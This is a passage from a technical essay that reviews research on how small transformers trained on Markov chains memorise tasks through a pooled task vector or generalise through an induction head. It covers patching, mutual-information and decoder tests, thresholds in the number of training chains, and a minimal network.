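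t-SNE can also lose real but weak structure, although Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that it recovers clusters that are separated well enough. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how language models represent instructions, found that a linear probe could assign vectors to their tasks with over 98% accuracy, even though the tasks had not looked separable in the study's two-dimensional plot. So the diffuse clouds early in training don't prove that $\varphi$ contained no information about the chain at that stage.

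Clusters would form even if the encoder were an untrained table of 100 random vectors, one for each ordered pair of states. Distances between pooled vectors would then be roughly proportional to distances between lists of pair frequencies. If we treat the pairs as independent, two 256-state sequences from the same chain have frequency lists about 0.09 apart, and two from different random chains have lists about 0.16 apart. The clusters in the trained network are therefore poor evidence that it has adapted the pair embeddings to its particular $K$ chains, though they are good evidence that it represents pairs and averages them.

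### Moving the vector to another sequence

Patching tests whether the network uses $\varphi$. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a batch of sequences $S_A$ and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran it on another batch, $S_B$, and replaced that layer's output at each position with the vector saved from the same position in $S_A$. All other inputs to the second MLP, including the current state, still came from $S_B$.

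If $\varphi$ is the only source of information about the chain, the patched network should infer the chain from $S_A$ but predict from the current state in $S_B$. A modified two-point memorising predictor describes this behaviour:

$$\hat\pi^{AB}_n(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(z = k \mid S_A)\; T^{(k)}_{\tau\, s_n^B}$$

The first letter of the label indicates which sequence determines the posterior, and the second letter indicates which sequence supplies the current state. The ordinary predictors for the two sequences are $AA$ and $BB$.

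The sticky and flipping chains from earlier show why this comparison is informative. Let $S_A$ be a long sequence from the sticky chain ending in state B, and $S_B$ a long sequence from the flipping chain ending in state A. If the network ignored the patch, it would predict the flipping chain's next state from A and give B a probability of 0.9. If the patch carried over a finished prediction, the network would predict as it did on $S_A$, and B would again get 0.9 because the sticky chain is likely to stay in B. The probability of B is 0.1 only if the patch transfers the identity of the chain and nothing else, because a sticky chain in state A usually stays there.

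The researchers scored how closely the network matched each predictor. They divided the KL divergence between the two by the divergence between the predictor and a uniform guess, then took the exponential of minus this ratio. The score is 1 for a perfect match and $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, when the network is only as close to the predictor as a uniform guess is.

In the 128-chain network, the result was as the circuit implies. Without a patch, the network's predictions were similar to the ordinary predictor for its own sequence. With a patch, they were similar to the mixed predictor that takes its posterior from the donor sequence and its current state from the recipient. (One sentence in the appendix swaps the labels of the two mixed predictors, but the definitions and the main text agree on this reading.)

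Two features of the set-up make this a cleaner test than patching often is. First, the patch creates a combination of activations that can occur in normal use, since every chain visits all ten states and any $\varphi$ can occur together with any current state. A common worry about patching is that it creates combinations that never occur in normal use, so that the network's response reveals little about its normal operation. Second, no attention layer comes after the patch, so the vector at position $n$ can only affect the prediction at position $n$, and no later layer can restore the original information from other positions.

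The experiment also worked on the simpler circuit that memorises with one-point statistics. Here the researchers replaced the output of the first attention layer, where the averaging happens, and compared the network with the one-point memorising predictor. The network's predictions again followed the donor's chain. These networks therefore seem to memorise by averaging into a task vector, whichever statistics they use.

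The patch doesn't show what form the information takes, because it moves all 64 numbers at once, including whatever parts of the average come from the state embeddings and the first attention layer instead of the first MLP. It also doesn't test whether $\varphi$ contains information about the length of the sequence, since the donor and recipient vectors come from the same position. The match to the mixed predictor is close but not exact, so there may be a minor second route for information about the chain. This possibility is relevant at $K = 128$, where the small traced circuit reproduces the full network's predictions poorly.

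### How many bits about the chain

Mutual information puts a number on how much one variable reveals about another. For the chain $z$ and the pooled vector $\varphi$ it is

$$I(z; \varphi) = H(z) - H(z \mid \varphi)$$

where $H(z) = -\sum_k P(z=k) \log_2 P(z=k)$ is the uncertainty about the chain before one sees $\varphi$, in bits, and $H(z \mid \varphi)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With $K$ equally likely chains, $H(z) = \log_2 K$, which is 5 bits for 32 chains and 7 bits for 128. The mutual information can't exceed this value, which Gibson and colleagues call the channel capacity.

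With the sticky and flipping chains, there is at most 1 bit of information to gain about which chain produced the sequence. A single transition, coded as a stay or a switch, points to the wrong chain one time in ten, so it provides only 0.53 bits. The average over ten transitions provides 0.997 bits.

For a vector of many continuous numbers the calculation is harder, and Gibson and colleagues estimated the result from an equivalent formula:

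$$I(z; \varphi) = h(\varphi) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(\varphi \mid z = k)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy of a continuous distribution with density $p$, $-\int p \log_2 p$. The first term measures how spread out $\varphi$ is over all chains together, and the second how spread out it is within one chain. They obtained both terms as follows:

1. They ran the network on all 100 possible two-state sequences and recorded the first MLP's output at the second state. This gave them the pair embeddings.
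2. They kept only the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that together account for 90% of the variance of these embeddings. This left at most 32 dimensions.
3. For each chain they computed the mean and covariance of $\varphi$ at $N = 128$, half the maximum sequence length, using the multinomial formulas for pair counts. They assumed that $\varphi$ has a Gaussian distribution with this mean and covariance.
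4. The entropy of a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ in $d$ dimensions is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\right]$, which supplies the second term. The distribution over all chains is an equal mixture of $K$ Gaussians, whose entropy has no such formula. They drew 1,000 samples from the mixture and averaged $-\log_2$ of its density.

The estimate grows towards $\log_2 K$ during training. By the end, $\varphi$ after 128 transitions is nearly sufficient to identify the chain.

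The researchers left one network, with $K = 64$, out of the plot. Its estimated information falls late in training, along with the number of principal components needed to reach 90% of the variance. They think this is probably an artefact of how they estimate the pair embeddings. That is plausible, particularly since its plotted vectors form clean clusters by the end of training. But the same procedure produced all the other curves, and an estimate this sensitive to how many components pass a cut-off could be wrong for them too.

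The procedure also measures a reconstruction of $\varphi$, not the vectors that the second attention layer produces. In a two-state sequence, the first attention layer has only two positions to attend to. Early in training, when it doesn't yet attend mostly to the previous position, its output on such a short sequence may depend on the pair much more than it does in the middle of a long one. This could make the estimate too high at early checkpoints.

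Gibson and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the earlier layers construct $\varphi$ specifically to discriminate between tasks. The table of random pair vectors is a reason for caution here too. By a rough calculation, averaging 64-dimensional random vectors over 128 transitions would identify one of 128 random chains almost every time, so its mutual information would be close to 7 bits. A value near the 7-bit maximum therefore shows that the encoder preserves information about pairs, but does not show whether it concentrates on the differences between the training chains. Testing this requires comparing $\varphi$ with vectors optimised either to preserve pair information or to distinguish the training chains.

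### Posterior or pair frequencies?

The results so far fit either a posterior code, in which $\varphi$ represents how probable each training chain is, or a statistics code, in which $\varphi$ represents the pair frequencies.

Theory permits both. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, argue that a good predictor's internal summary of a sequence should be a predictive sufficient statistic. This is any summary $s$ that leaves nothing else in the sequence useful for prediction:

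$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

If the data are independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, the usual sufficient statistics, such as the mean and variance for a Gaussian, meet this condition. If the data come from one of a finite set of distributions, the posterior over that set also does. Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on both kinds of data and recovered the expected quantities with probes. For a finite set of Markov chains, either the pair counts or the posterior is enough, provided the network also has the current state. The pair counts require the first state as well.

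In this circuit, the posterior code and the statistics code are both linear functions of the pair frequencies, but the statistics code keeps more information about them. In the two-state example, a posterior code needs only the average of the stay-or-switch feature, because the share of time spent in A doesn't help distinguish the sticky chain from the flipping one. That average is +1 for both AAAAAAAA and BBBBBBBB, so a statistics code would also have to keep the share of time spent in A.

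The term "posterior" is slightly imprecise here, because an average can hold only the evidence per transition for each chain, and a later layer has to convert that evidence into probabilities. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a similar process in transformers trained on data from causal models, where the residual stream represents beliefs and layer normalisation turns that representation into an approximate posterior.

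To find out which code the network uses, Gibson and colleagues trained two linear decoders on $\varphi$. The identity decoder was trained to identify which of the $K$ training chains generated a sequence. Its loss is lowest when its outputs equal the posterior probabilities, so it in effect tests for the posterior. The statistics decoder was trained to output the two-point statistics of sequences from new chains. The researchers averaged each decoder's loss over all positions.

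The raw losses of the two decoders can't show which code the averaged vector contains, because they measure different things and each code contains much of the other's information. For example, log-likelihoods are essentially weighted sums of pair counts, so a linear decoder could identify chains quite well from a code that contains only statistics.

The researchers therefore built two reference points for each decoder. For the first, they trained a stripped-down version of the circuit jointly with its linear decoder on a single objective. This circuit has the same width as the transformer, and it looks up a learned vector for each pair and averages these vectors. They treat its loss as the best that this kind of circuit can achieve on the objective. For the second, the cross-objective baseline, they took the stripped-down circuit trained for the opposite objective, froze its vectors, and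 trained a new decoder on them. The new decoder's loss measures, for example, how well a linear decoder can recover the chain's identity from a vector optimised to represent statistics.

They then rescaled the transformer's loss for each objective $i$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{model}} - \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{optimal}}}{\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{cross}} - \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{optimal}}}$$

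The value is 0 if $\varphi$ is as good for the objective as a vector trained only for that objective, and 1 if it is no better than a vector trained for the other one. For example, if the best possible identity loss were 0.2 and the cross-objective loss were 0.6 (both invented numbers), a transformer with a loss of 0.3 would get 0.25.

For the two-point statistics, the rescaled loss was above 1 at every width and every $K$ that Gibson and colleagues tried. For identity, it was below 1 only when $K$ was small enough for the network's width. They conclude that $\varphi$ represents the posterior over tasks.

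For small $K$, the evidence supports a posterior code. The vector contains more accessible information about the chain's identity than a statistics code would, and less about the statistics than even a dedicated posterior code does. For larger $K$, where both rescaled losses are at or above 1, the test doesn't identify either code. This may be partly because the reference circuits learn their pair vectors freely and average them exactly, whereas the transformer has to produce its pair vectors with an MLP and only approximates an average, which would raise both of its rescaled losses. A linear decoder can also miss information that the second MLP, which is nonlinear, may be able to use.

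### Separable, decodable and causally used

The four tests concern three properties. Activations are separable by task if those from different tasks lie in different regions. A quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. An activation is causally used if changing it changes the output as we would expect from its supposed content.

These properties often occur together. For instance, if each chain forms one tight cluster, a linear decoder can identify the chain, because assigning a vector to the nearest cluster mean is a linear rule. But none of the three properties guarantees another, and the Markov-chain network is simple enough to show why.

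In the two-state case, suppose the vector at one position after the first attention layer consists of just the current and previous states, each coded as ±1. The four possible vectors are the corners of a square, so they are well separated. Stays occupy two opposite corners and switches the other two. No straight line divides stays from switches, so the distinction is not linearly decodable, and a linear probe for it does no better than chance. The model still uses this information causally, because the first MLP computes the "stay or switch" feature from the vector, and patching in a corner of the other kind would change the feature's value.

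The reverse case occurs at position 200 of a longer sequence. There, $\varphi$ identifies the chain almost perfectly, so a probe would succeed. But overwriting $\varphi$ at that position has no effect on the prediction at position 201, because there is no later attention layer to carry it there.

Larger networks show the same mismatches. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer trained to count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vector for an object's location changed the answer, even though a linear probe recovered the total count from that vector only poorly. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching no longer affected the answer. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, could identify the task with 100% accuracy from one position in a language model's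 prompt, but replacing the activation there never made the model switch tasks. Replacing the activations at all the example positions at once made it switch in about 17% of cases on average over all pairs of tasks, and in up to 96% for the most compatible pair. They conclude that the information is spread over many positions, so the model can do without any single one.

A failed intervention can also be inconclusive. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's answers along a direction found by a probe. The intervention changed none of 400 answers at the position chosen to check that the method worked, so the study drew no causal conclusion either way. The patching result for the Markov chains doesn't have this problem, because patching changed the predictions to those the mixed predictor specifies.

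Information that can be decoded from a model's activations may not be what the model uses to produce its output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a language model sequences from hidden Markov models, in which the states of a chain are visible only through noisy signals. Probes recovered several candidate summaries of the sequence from the same activations, including the posterior over the hidden state and simple pair statistics. Patching then showed that the model's output depended most on another candidate, a softened form of counting short stretches of signals. In a similar experiment, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found that posteriors were highly decodable even though the model's predictions matched those of a simpler model. Gibson and colleagues' patch establishes that the second MLP uses $\varphi$, and their decoders establish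 that, for small $K$, $\varphi$ contains a posterior in simple form. Showing that the MLP relies on that posterior would require patching only the directions in which the identity decoder finds it, leaving the rest of $\varphi$ unchanged.

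## How the number of training chains decides between the average and an induction head

Gibson and colleagues' network relies on the pooled vector from early in training only if it is trained on few chains. When they trained it on more than about 94 chains, the second attention layer first learned to pick out particular positions instead of averaging over all positions, and the network predicted well even on new chains. At intermediate numbers of chains, the layer returned to averaging with further training. Two competing explanations for why the number of chains matters are that a network lacks the capacity to store more chains, or that it finds another solution before it has had time to memorise them.

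### How an induction head predicts

A statistical induction head computes how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence so far. For example, in the sequence C A B A C A B B A, the current state is A, which has been followed by B twice and by C once.

1. As in the memorising circuit, the first attention layer adds the previous state to the vector at each position, here in a separate set of directions. The vector at position 3 then contains B as its own state and A as the state before it.
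2. The second attention layer compares the current state with the stored previous state at each position. Its scores are high where the two match, at positions 3, 5 and 7.
3. The same layer averages the states at those positions. They are B, C and B, so the result is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.
4. The second MLP and the final linear map convert these frequencies into scores for the next state.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* gives explicit weights for such a circuit, showing that two attention layers can find the two-point statistics without an MLP. In the network Gibson and colleagues trained, the second layer computes its queries, keys and values mostly from the first MLP's output, so that MLP is also part of the circuit. They consider the two versions functionally equivalent.

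How sharply the second layer selects depends on the strength of its response to a match, $\beta$. In a simplified version of the circuit, where the first layer attends only to the previous position, the weight on position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{nj} = \frac{e^{\beta\,[s_{j-1} = s_n]}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,[s_{i-1} = s_n]}}$$

The bracket is 1 if the two states are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose 26 of 256 positions match. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal, so the matching positions get 10% of the total weight. At $\beta = 5$ they get 94%. The same attention layer can therefore serve either circuit.

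An induction head stores no transition probabilities, so it works equally well on new chains and training chains. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) independently found the same two attention patterns in small transformers trained on between 1 and 10,000 chains with 30 states each. Networks that memorised had uniform attention over the whole sequence, while networks that generalised had the induction pattern. Even one training chain was enough for generalisation if the researchers randomly relabelled its states for every sequence, because the network then had no fixed transition matrix to memorise.

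### Why the training loss favours memorising

Two-point memorising nears its best performance after about 100 states, while two-point generalising takes about 10,000 to match it. We can estimate how much this difference matters in training from each predictor's extra loss.

For memorising, there is a simple bound. If all $K$ chains are equally likely beforehand and chain $k$ produced the sequence $S$, the memorising predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of

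$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} p_j(S) \;\ge\; \frac{p_k(S)}{K}$$

Taking logarithms shows that its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the chain by at most $\log K$, however long the sequence. For 128 chains, this bound is 4.9, or less than 0.02 per state over 256 states.

A generalising predictor has no such bound. A standard approximation puts the extra loss from estimating unknown probabilities at half the number of free parameters divided by the number of observations. Each column has nine free probabilities, and after $n$ states the network has seen about $n/10$ transitions out of each state, so the extra loss is about

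$$\frac{9}{2 \cdot n/10} = \frac{45}{n}$$

At 10,000 states this is 0.0045. The approximation is poor for short sequences, but the counting formula itself gives an average extra loss of roughly 0.2 per state over 256 states. The loss from uniform guessing is only 0.37 higher than the loss from knowing the chain, so the generalising predictor achieves only about half of the possible improvement.

An ideal two-point memorising predictor would therefore have the lower training loss even with a billion chains, since $\log 10^9$ is only about 21. It is puzzling, then, that networks trained on a few hundred chains generalise at all.

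One-point memorising is less robust. As the number of chains grows, more of them have similar state frequencies, and Gibson and colleagues found that the loss of one-point memorising eventually rises above that of two-point generalising. This matters because, when there are few chains, their network goes through one-point memorising before it reaches two-point memorising.

### Three courses of training

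All of Gibson and colleagues' networks first learn to predict from the frequencies of single states. What happens next depends on the number of training chains.

| Training chains | What follows one-point generalising |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | One-point memorising, then gradually two-point memorising with the pooled vector |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | An induction head, later replaced by two-point memorising |
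| Above about 7,000 | An induction head that remains |

To find the lower threshold, the researchers measured how much of the second layer's attention falls on states that come right after earlier occurrences of the current state. They counted a network as having an induction head if this share exceeded 0.45 at any point in 10,000 training steps, and searched for the number of chains at which that starts to happen. The lowest loss the networks reached on new chains falls sharply at the same number. Above the threshold, the number of chains does not affect when the induction head appears.

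The upper threshold is an extrapolation, and its value is much less certain.

### Room or time

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had found a similar change in linear regression. Each task was a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers, and the transformer received up to 16 inputs $x$ with noisy values of $w \cdot x$. The memorising predictor averages the training vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which estimates $w$ from the examples and assumes only that $w$ came from a Gaussian distribution.

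With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor, and with more it moved towards ridge regression. The sharper threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training sequences per task brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. Raventós and colleagues stressed that a network above the threshold can solve new tasks because it departs from the best predictor for its own training data.

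Larger networks in these experiments needed more training chains before an induction head dominated, which could be because they can store more chains or because they memorise them faster. Park and colleagues preferred the second explanation for their Markov chains. Making the network four times wider raised the number of chains needed from 64 to 1,024. They saw no reason why a wider network should be less able to build an induction head, so they concluded that it memorised faster. With two-state chains, which have only two free probabilities each, the induction head almost never won, even with 2,048 chains.

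Nguyen and Reddy (2024) worked out how such a race could happen in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their network receives 100 items with labels of +1 or −1, then one of those items again without its label. It can supply the missing label either by finding it in the sequence with its attention layer or by memorising a fixed list of labelled items in its MLP. Networks trained on lists much shorter than about 10,000 items memorised them, and those trained on much longer lists learned to look the label up in the sequence.

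They explained this with a simplified model in which the two parts contribute separately to the prediction. The attention part has a matching strength $\beta$ and a strength $w$ with which it passes on the label it finds. Early in training these grow as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the sequence, and $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. (The other coefficient, $c_2$, also depends on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1.) Memorising drives $c_1$ towards zero, which slows both equations. If the MLP memorises the whole list first, the attention layer never learns to look labels up. If the MLP can't memorise it perfectly, $c_1$ stays positive and the attention layer always gets there in the end.

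The model also explains why networks close to the threshold usually learn one solution or the other rather than a mixture. The training time attention needs depends exponentially on the starting weights, so small random differences in those weights determine which part finishes first.

### Why the induction head forms suddenly

For Markov chains, a race between memorising and forming an induction head requires the head to form at a roughly fixed time while memorising slows down with every added chain. Gibson and colleagues studied how the head forms in an attention-only network, in the limit of unlimited training chains. All ten states are statistically alike, so the researchers could describe the network's content-based attention and output with eight numbers, alongside its preferences for relative positions. Almost all the learning involves the first layer's preference for the previous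 position, $\delta$, and the matching strength, $\beta$.

Neither seems useful without the other. The second layer has nothing to match until the first has stored the previous states, and storing them is pointless until the second layer looks for matches. A simple calculation accordingly finds no first-order benefit from increasing either one. A more careful calculation finds two weak benefits:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - c_\delta\, \delta - c_\beta\, \beta, \qquad c_\delta \approx \frac{F}{3N}, \qquad c_\beta \approx \frac{I\, H_N}{3N}$$

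Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss of one-point generalising, $N$ is the sequence length, and $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which grows like $\log N$.

The quantity $F$ is about 0.08. It is positive because some states tend to repeat, so a random chain is back in the same state after two steps with an average probability of about 10.8% rather than 10%. A little extra weight on the previous state therefore improves even a prediction based on state frequencies. The quantity $I$ is also positive. Until the first layer singles out the previous position, it outputs an average of all earlier states. At a position whose state often follows the current one, that average contains slightly more of the current state than usual, so even weak matching helps.

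These effects slowly push $\delta$ and $\beta$ upwards. Once both are around 1, the exponentials in the attention weights make the loss drop steeply. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* similarly found that the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer already is to its final weights. It also reports that the simpler one-point solution may slow learning, since the network learned two-point prediction faster when the training chains were changed so that state frequencies were not useful.

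Gibson and colleagues tested their account by resampling the second-to-last state of every sequence, which removes the benefit from $F$. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. They also predicted that for sequences of fixed length the head should form in time proportional to $N/\log N$, and confirmed this with plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding. This prediction fails with the rotary encoding that their main network uses. The theory gives a good reason why the head forms reliably and abruptly, but it can't be used to calculate the threshold of 94 chains.

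### Testing the race

The first evidence for a race is that networks trained at the threshold had different outcomes. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, each with a different random seed, on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. All 64 were the same size, so storage capacity alone can't explain the difference.

They describe the competition with a formula for two circuits, $a$ and $b$, that share the prediction:

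$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\, \hat\pi_a + (1 - \vartheta)\, \hat\pi_b$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. The share $\vartheta$ also scales each circuit's learning signal. At $\vartheta = 0.9$, circuit $b$'s signal is multiplied by only 0.1. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if the trailing circuit would eventually predict better.

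To test this, the researchers changed how fast the network learned each circuit separately. They slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous position to a tenth of normal. This changes how the weights train, but not what the network computes with given weights. The threshold roughly doubled. I find this the most convincing of their experiments because it changed neither the network's capacity nor the loss of any predictor.

 

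In the opposite experiment, they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. The network learned a vector for each chain, and the researchers added this vector to that MLP's input. The threshold rose about tenfold. With few chains, memorising became faster, while with many, the induction head formed at its usual time. This result is harder to interpret because the network no longer has to infer the chain. That makes memorising more accurate as well as faster, and either change could raise the threshold.

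### From the induction head back to the average

An induction head that forms first can still be displaced later, because it leaves an extra loss of roughly 0.2 per state, which the network can reduce only by storing its training chains. Park and colleagues observed this in a network trained on 128 chains. After about 600 steps, an induction head appeared, and predictions improved on both training chains and new ones. Then predictions got worse on new chains but not on training chains. The researchers could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from the MLP's neurons after this change, but not while the induction head dominated.

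Gibson and colleagues measured how long the generalising stage lasts. They timed the interval from the sharp drop in loss at the start of this stage to the point where the training loss falls below that of the two-point generalising predictor, which is impossible without some memorising. The interval gets longer as the number of chains grows, and they fitted it with

$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-\gamma}$$

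plus a linear term. The best fit has $\gamma \approx 2$ and $K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$. Without the linear term, this would make the delay at 6,000 chains 36 times as long as at 1,000, and infinite at 7,000.

A second estimate comes from individual chains. The researchers counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than the generalising predictor's. They chose this margin because networks trained on unlimited chains, which have nothing to memorise, show chance differences of about that size. The share of memorised chains follows an S-shaped curve during training, and the researchers estimated its final level for each number of chains. Beyond about 256 chains, this level falls along a straight line that reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

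The two estimates agree in order of magnitude, but each depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A delay that grows very steeply can look much like one that becomes infinite at a finite number of chains. The second estimate also depends on the margin, because removing it changes the slope of the decline. A storage limit is still plausible, because the second MLP has only about 33,000 weights. The transition matrices of 256 chains contain 23,040 free probabilities to store, and those of 7,000 chains would contain 630,000.

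On this account, both of the original explanations are right, but for different thresholds. Whether an induction head forms at all depends on training time, and whether it lasts depends on the network's capacity. The high threshold that Raventós and colleagues found resembles the upper threshold, because it separates networks that drift towards memorising with more training from networks that don't.

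### Loss, complexity and the amount of data

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) takes a more abstract approach and treats training itself as Bayesian inference over whole predictors. The network's behaviour is an average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one, each weighted according to its loss and complexity. The paper assumes a preference for simple solutions and that loss falls with more data according to a power law. In this account, the network returns to memorising because the lower loss of a predictor that stores many tasks counts for more as training data accumulate, and eventually outweighs its complexity.

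This account is general because it doesn't depend on how the circuits work. But it doesn't easily explain the experiment with the reduced gradient, where the threshold doubled even though the loss and the complexity of both predictors stayed the same. To cover this case, complexity would have to include how hard it is for a particular network to learn a solution.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) replaces the assumed power law with a calculation. In its model, the tasks are $K$ topics, each a random probability distribution over $V$ words. A document consists of $L$ words drawn independently from one topic, so word order carries no information and the network needs no induction head. The generalising predictor uses the word counts with one added to each, and the memorising predictor identifies the topic and uses its stored probabilities. Cagnetta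 and Christensen call the memorising predictor "specialised" because it stores the topics rather than the training documents.

With $M$ training documents, each topic has about $ML/K$ words from which a learner can estimate its $V-1$ free probabilities. The same rule of half the parameters per observation gives the specialised predictor an extra loss of

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{K(V-1)}{2ML}$$

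Specialising therefore requires many more training words than the $KV$ probabilities that define the topics. The counting rule is the same for every topic. It is a linear map from word counts to predictions, with $V^2$ parameters, and becomes worth learning once the error in estimating them is smaller than its advantage $G$ over uniform guessing:

$$M \gtrsim \frac{V^2}{2LG}$$

The number of topics doesn't appear in this condition. Comparing the two scales shows that the counting rule comes first if $K$ is much larger than $V/(2G)$. For 32 words and documents of 128 words, $G$ is about 0.24, so the threshold is about 70 topics.

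The theory predicts that the counting rule appears after an amount of data that doesn't depend on the number of topics, lasts for a period proportional to that number, and then gives way to the specialised predictor. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers with many combinations of topics, words and documents, and found both predicted scales without fitting any parameters. When they plotted the loss against $ML/KV$, the curves for the later stage coincided, and the loss on new topics rose where the loss on training topics fell.

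These limits depend on the amount of data, and Gibson and colleagues train on far more than the limits require. Each training step contains 128 sequences of 256 states, or nearly 33,000 transitions, whereas 94 chains have only 8,460 free probabilities. An ideal learner could estimate all of them accurately within a few dozen steps. The transformer takes much longer because gradient descent is slow to build the circuits, so the topic model can't replace the race as an explanation of the lower threshold. In both theories, the time needed to memorise grows with the number of tasks, while the time needed to generalise is independent of it.

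Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the network must eventually stop using the counting rule as the training data grow, unless a limit on its parameters or training prevents the change. Gibson and colleagues propose that a limit on parameters, mainly in the second MLP, explains their upper threshold. That MLP has to turn the pooled vector into the stored probabilities of thousands of chains.

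## A network reduced to encoding, averaging and decoding

Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network without attention layers to find out which part of the memorising circuit limits the number of chains it can handle. The network consists of an encoder, an exact average and a decoder, and they could change each part separately. When trained on few chains, the network memorises them as the transformer does. When trained on very many, it learns to predict new chains about as well as the two-point generalising predictor, even though it can't form an induction head.

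### What remains of the transformer

Let $x_i$ be the one-hot vector of state $s_i$, and let $\oplus$ join two vectors end to end. After $n$ states the network computes

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \text{MLP}_1(x_{i+1} \oplus x_i), \qquad z_n = \text{MLP}_2(x_n \oplus \varphi_n)$$

As in the transformer, the ten numbers in $z_n$ are scores for the possible next states.

| Step | Transformer | Minimal network |
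|---|---|---|
| Finding the previous state | First attention layer | Part of the input |
| Embedding the pair | First MLP | First MLP |
| Averaging | Second attention layer, with nearly equal weights | Exact mean |
| Passing on the current state | Inside the latest pair embedding | Directly |
| Decoding | MLP with one hidden layer, then a linear map | MLP with two hidden layers in the standard version |

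These replacements require the first attention layer to copy the previous state into separate directions, and the second to weight all positions equally. With ten states, a 64-dimensional residual stream has enough room for the copying.

The main advantage of the minimal network is that the size of $\varphi$, $D_\varphi$, can be set separately. In the transformer, $\varphi$ has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so enlarging it means enlarging the whole network. The minimal network is still trained on sequences of up to 256 states and still predicts at every position.

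### What limits memorising

Gibson and colleagues compared the network's loss with that of the two-point generalising predictor, as they had for the transformer. With few chains, the network had a lower loss than the predictor on training chains and a higher one on new chains, as expected from memorising. With more chains, its advantage on the training chains shrank and then disappeared. They treat the number of chains at which this happens as the counterpart of the transformer's upper threshold, which they put at about 7,000. They searched for this number in each version of the network with runs of 400,000 training steps.

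A second hidden layer in the encoder made almost no difference. This makes sense because the encoder is only a lookup table for 100 pairs, and one hidden layer can produce any such table. The unit $\max(0,\, a_\mu + b_\tau - 1)$, where $a_\mu$ is 1 if the previous state is $\mu$ and $b_\tau$ is 1 if the current state is $\tau$, is 1 for the pair $(\mu, \tau)$ and 0 for every other pair. A hundred such units, one for each pair, followed by a linear map can assign any vector to any pair.

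The decoder's depth mattered much more. In the main text, Gibson and colleagues write that removing one of its two hidden layers lowers the threshold by a factor of ten. In the appendix, they write that the threshold rises from about 100 chains with one hidden layer to between 1,000 and 10,000 with two, a factor of ten to a hundred. Decoding is harder than encoding because $\varphi$ is slightly different for every sequence, and the decoder must still produce the right column of the right matrix. For 1,000 chains, there are 10,000 such columns.

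A larger $\varphi$ also raised the threshold. The main text describes the growth as roughly exponential while $\varphi$ has fewer than 100 dimensions. The appendix describes the relationship as "non-trivial", with the threshold growing faster once $\varphi$ has more than about 60 dimensions. The two descriptions may be compatible, because any exponential gets steeper on a linear scale. But if the growth also speeds up on a logarithmic scale, a single exponential doesn't fit the whole range.

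The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is the decoder's ability to turn task vectors into transition probabilities, rather than the encoder's ability to separate the chains. The depth experiments support this. The effect of $D_\varphi$ is harder to interpret, because a larger vector can both carry more information and make the chains easier for the decoder to tell apart. The 400,000-step limit also leaves some doubt, since a deeper decoder might reach the required loss by learning faster rather than by storing more.

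The thresholds don't carry over to the transformer. Its decoder has one hidden layer, which in the minimal network is enough for only about 100 chains, far fewer than 7,000. One likely reason is that the transformer can memorise some chains and use its induction head for the others, and still have a lower average loss than the generalising predictor. The minimal network has no induction head, so it is a better guide to which component matters than to how many chains a transformer can memorise.

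### Predicting new chains from an average

Nothing in the equations forces the network to memorise. Take the sequence C A B A C A B B A, which served earlier to illustrate the induction head. It has eight transitions. Suppose the encoder gives every ordered pair of states its own entry in $\varphi$. The average is then a table of pair frequencies:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
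| from B | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| from C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

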